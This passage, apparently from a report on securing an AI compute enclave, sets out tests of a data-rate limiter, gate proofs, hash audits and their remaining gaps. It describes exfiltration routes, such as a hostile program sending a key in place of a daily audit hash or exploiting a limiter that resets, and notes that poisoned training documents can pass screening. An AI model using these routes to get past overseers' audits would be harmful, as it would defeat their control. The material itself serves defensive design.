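5. **Try to break it.** Testers send data from inside as fast as they can while a separate meter outside counts what arrives. They should also cut the power repeatedly. If the limiter forgets its count when it restarts, each restart gives a thief a fresh allowance.

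6. **Keep measuring.** The outside meter stays in place permanently and raises an alarm if the total is too high. Inspectors return after any building work or change of equipment.

Even if all of this succeeds, a 256-bit key could still leave the enclave in the first millisecond. To protect keys, the developer has to show separately that no program able to write to the outgoing link can read them, and that the two-run tests find no difference when the keys change.

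### Evidence that nothing unapproved enters

"Approved" has to mean something that a machine can check. For software, it might mean a current release with signatures from two reviewers. For training data, it might mean a batch that passed a particular version of the screening software, and for prompts, a permitted length and format. The evidence would then include:

1. **A list of entrances.** It covers the inward link, management ports, drives, replacement parts and anything that staff carry in.

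2. **A proof about the gate.** Engineers prove that the program at the entrance releases an item only after its check succeeds. The program has to be short enough for this to be feasible.

3. **Tests with forbidden items.** Testers submit an unsigned program, a signed one with a single bit changed, and an old release with a valid signature and a known flaw. They also send malformed packets, because an attack on the receiving software could succeed before the gate checks anything.

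4. **A comparison of records.** The gate records the hash of each item and the reason for its approval. An auditor then calculates the hashes of everything stored in the enclave and looks for files without a matching record. One such file is enough to disprove the claim. Malicious code that exists only in a computer's working memory would leave no file to find, so the auditor also needs to restart machines from approved software.

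Even complete evidence of this kind doesn't show that everything in the enclave is harmless. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment could all pass screening and enter with valid approval.

The audit can also create a risk to secrecy. Suppose the enclave sends out one combined hash of its contents every day, so that staff outside can compare it with the value they expect. A hostile program could send an encryption key instead, because a hash is often 256 bits long and looks random, just like a key. Staff would notice the mismatch only after the key had gone. It is safer to send the expected hash in and let out a single bit that shows whether it matched. The program could falsify that bit too, so an auditor still has to go in from time to time and check the machines.
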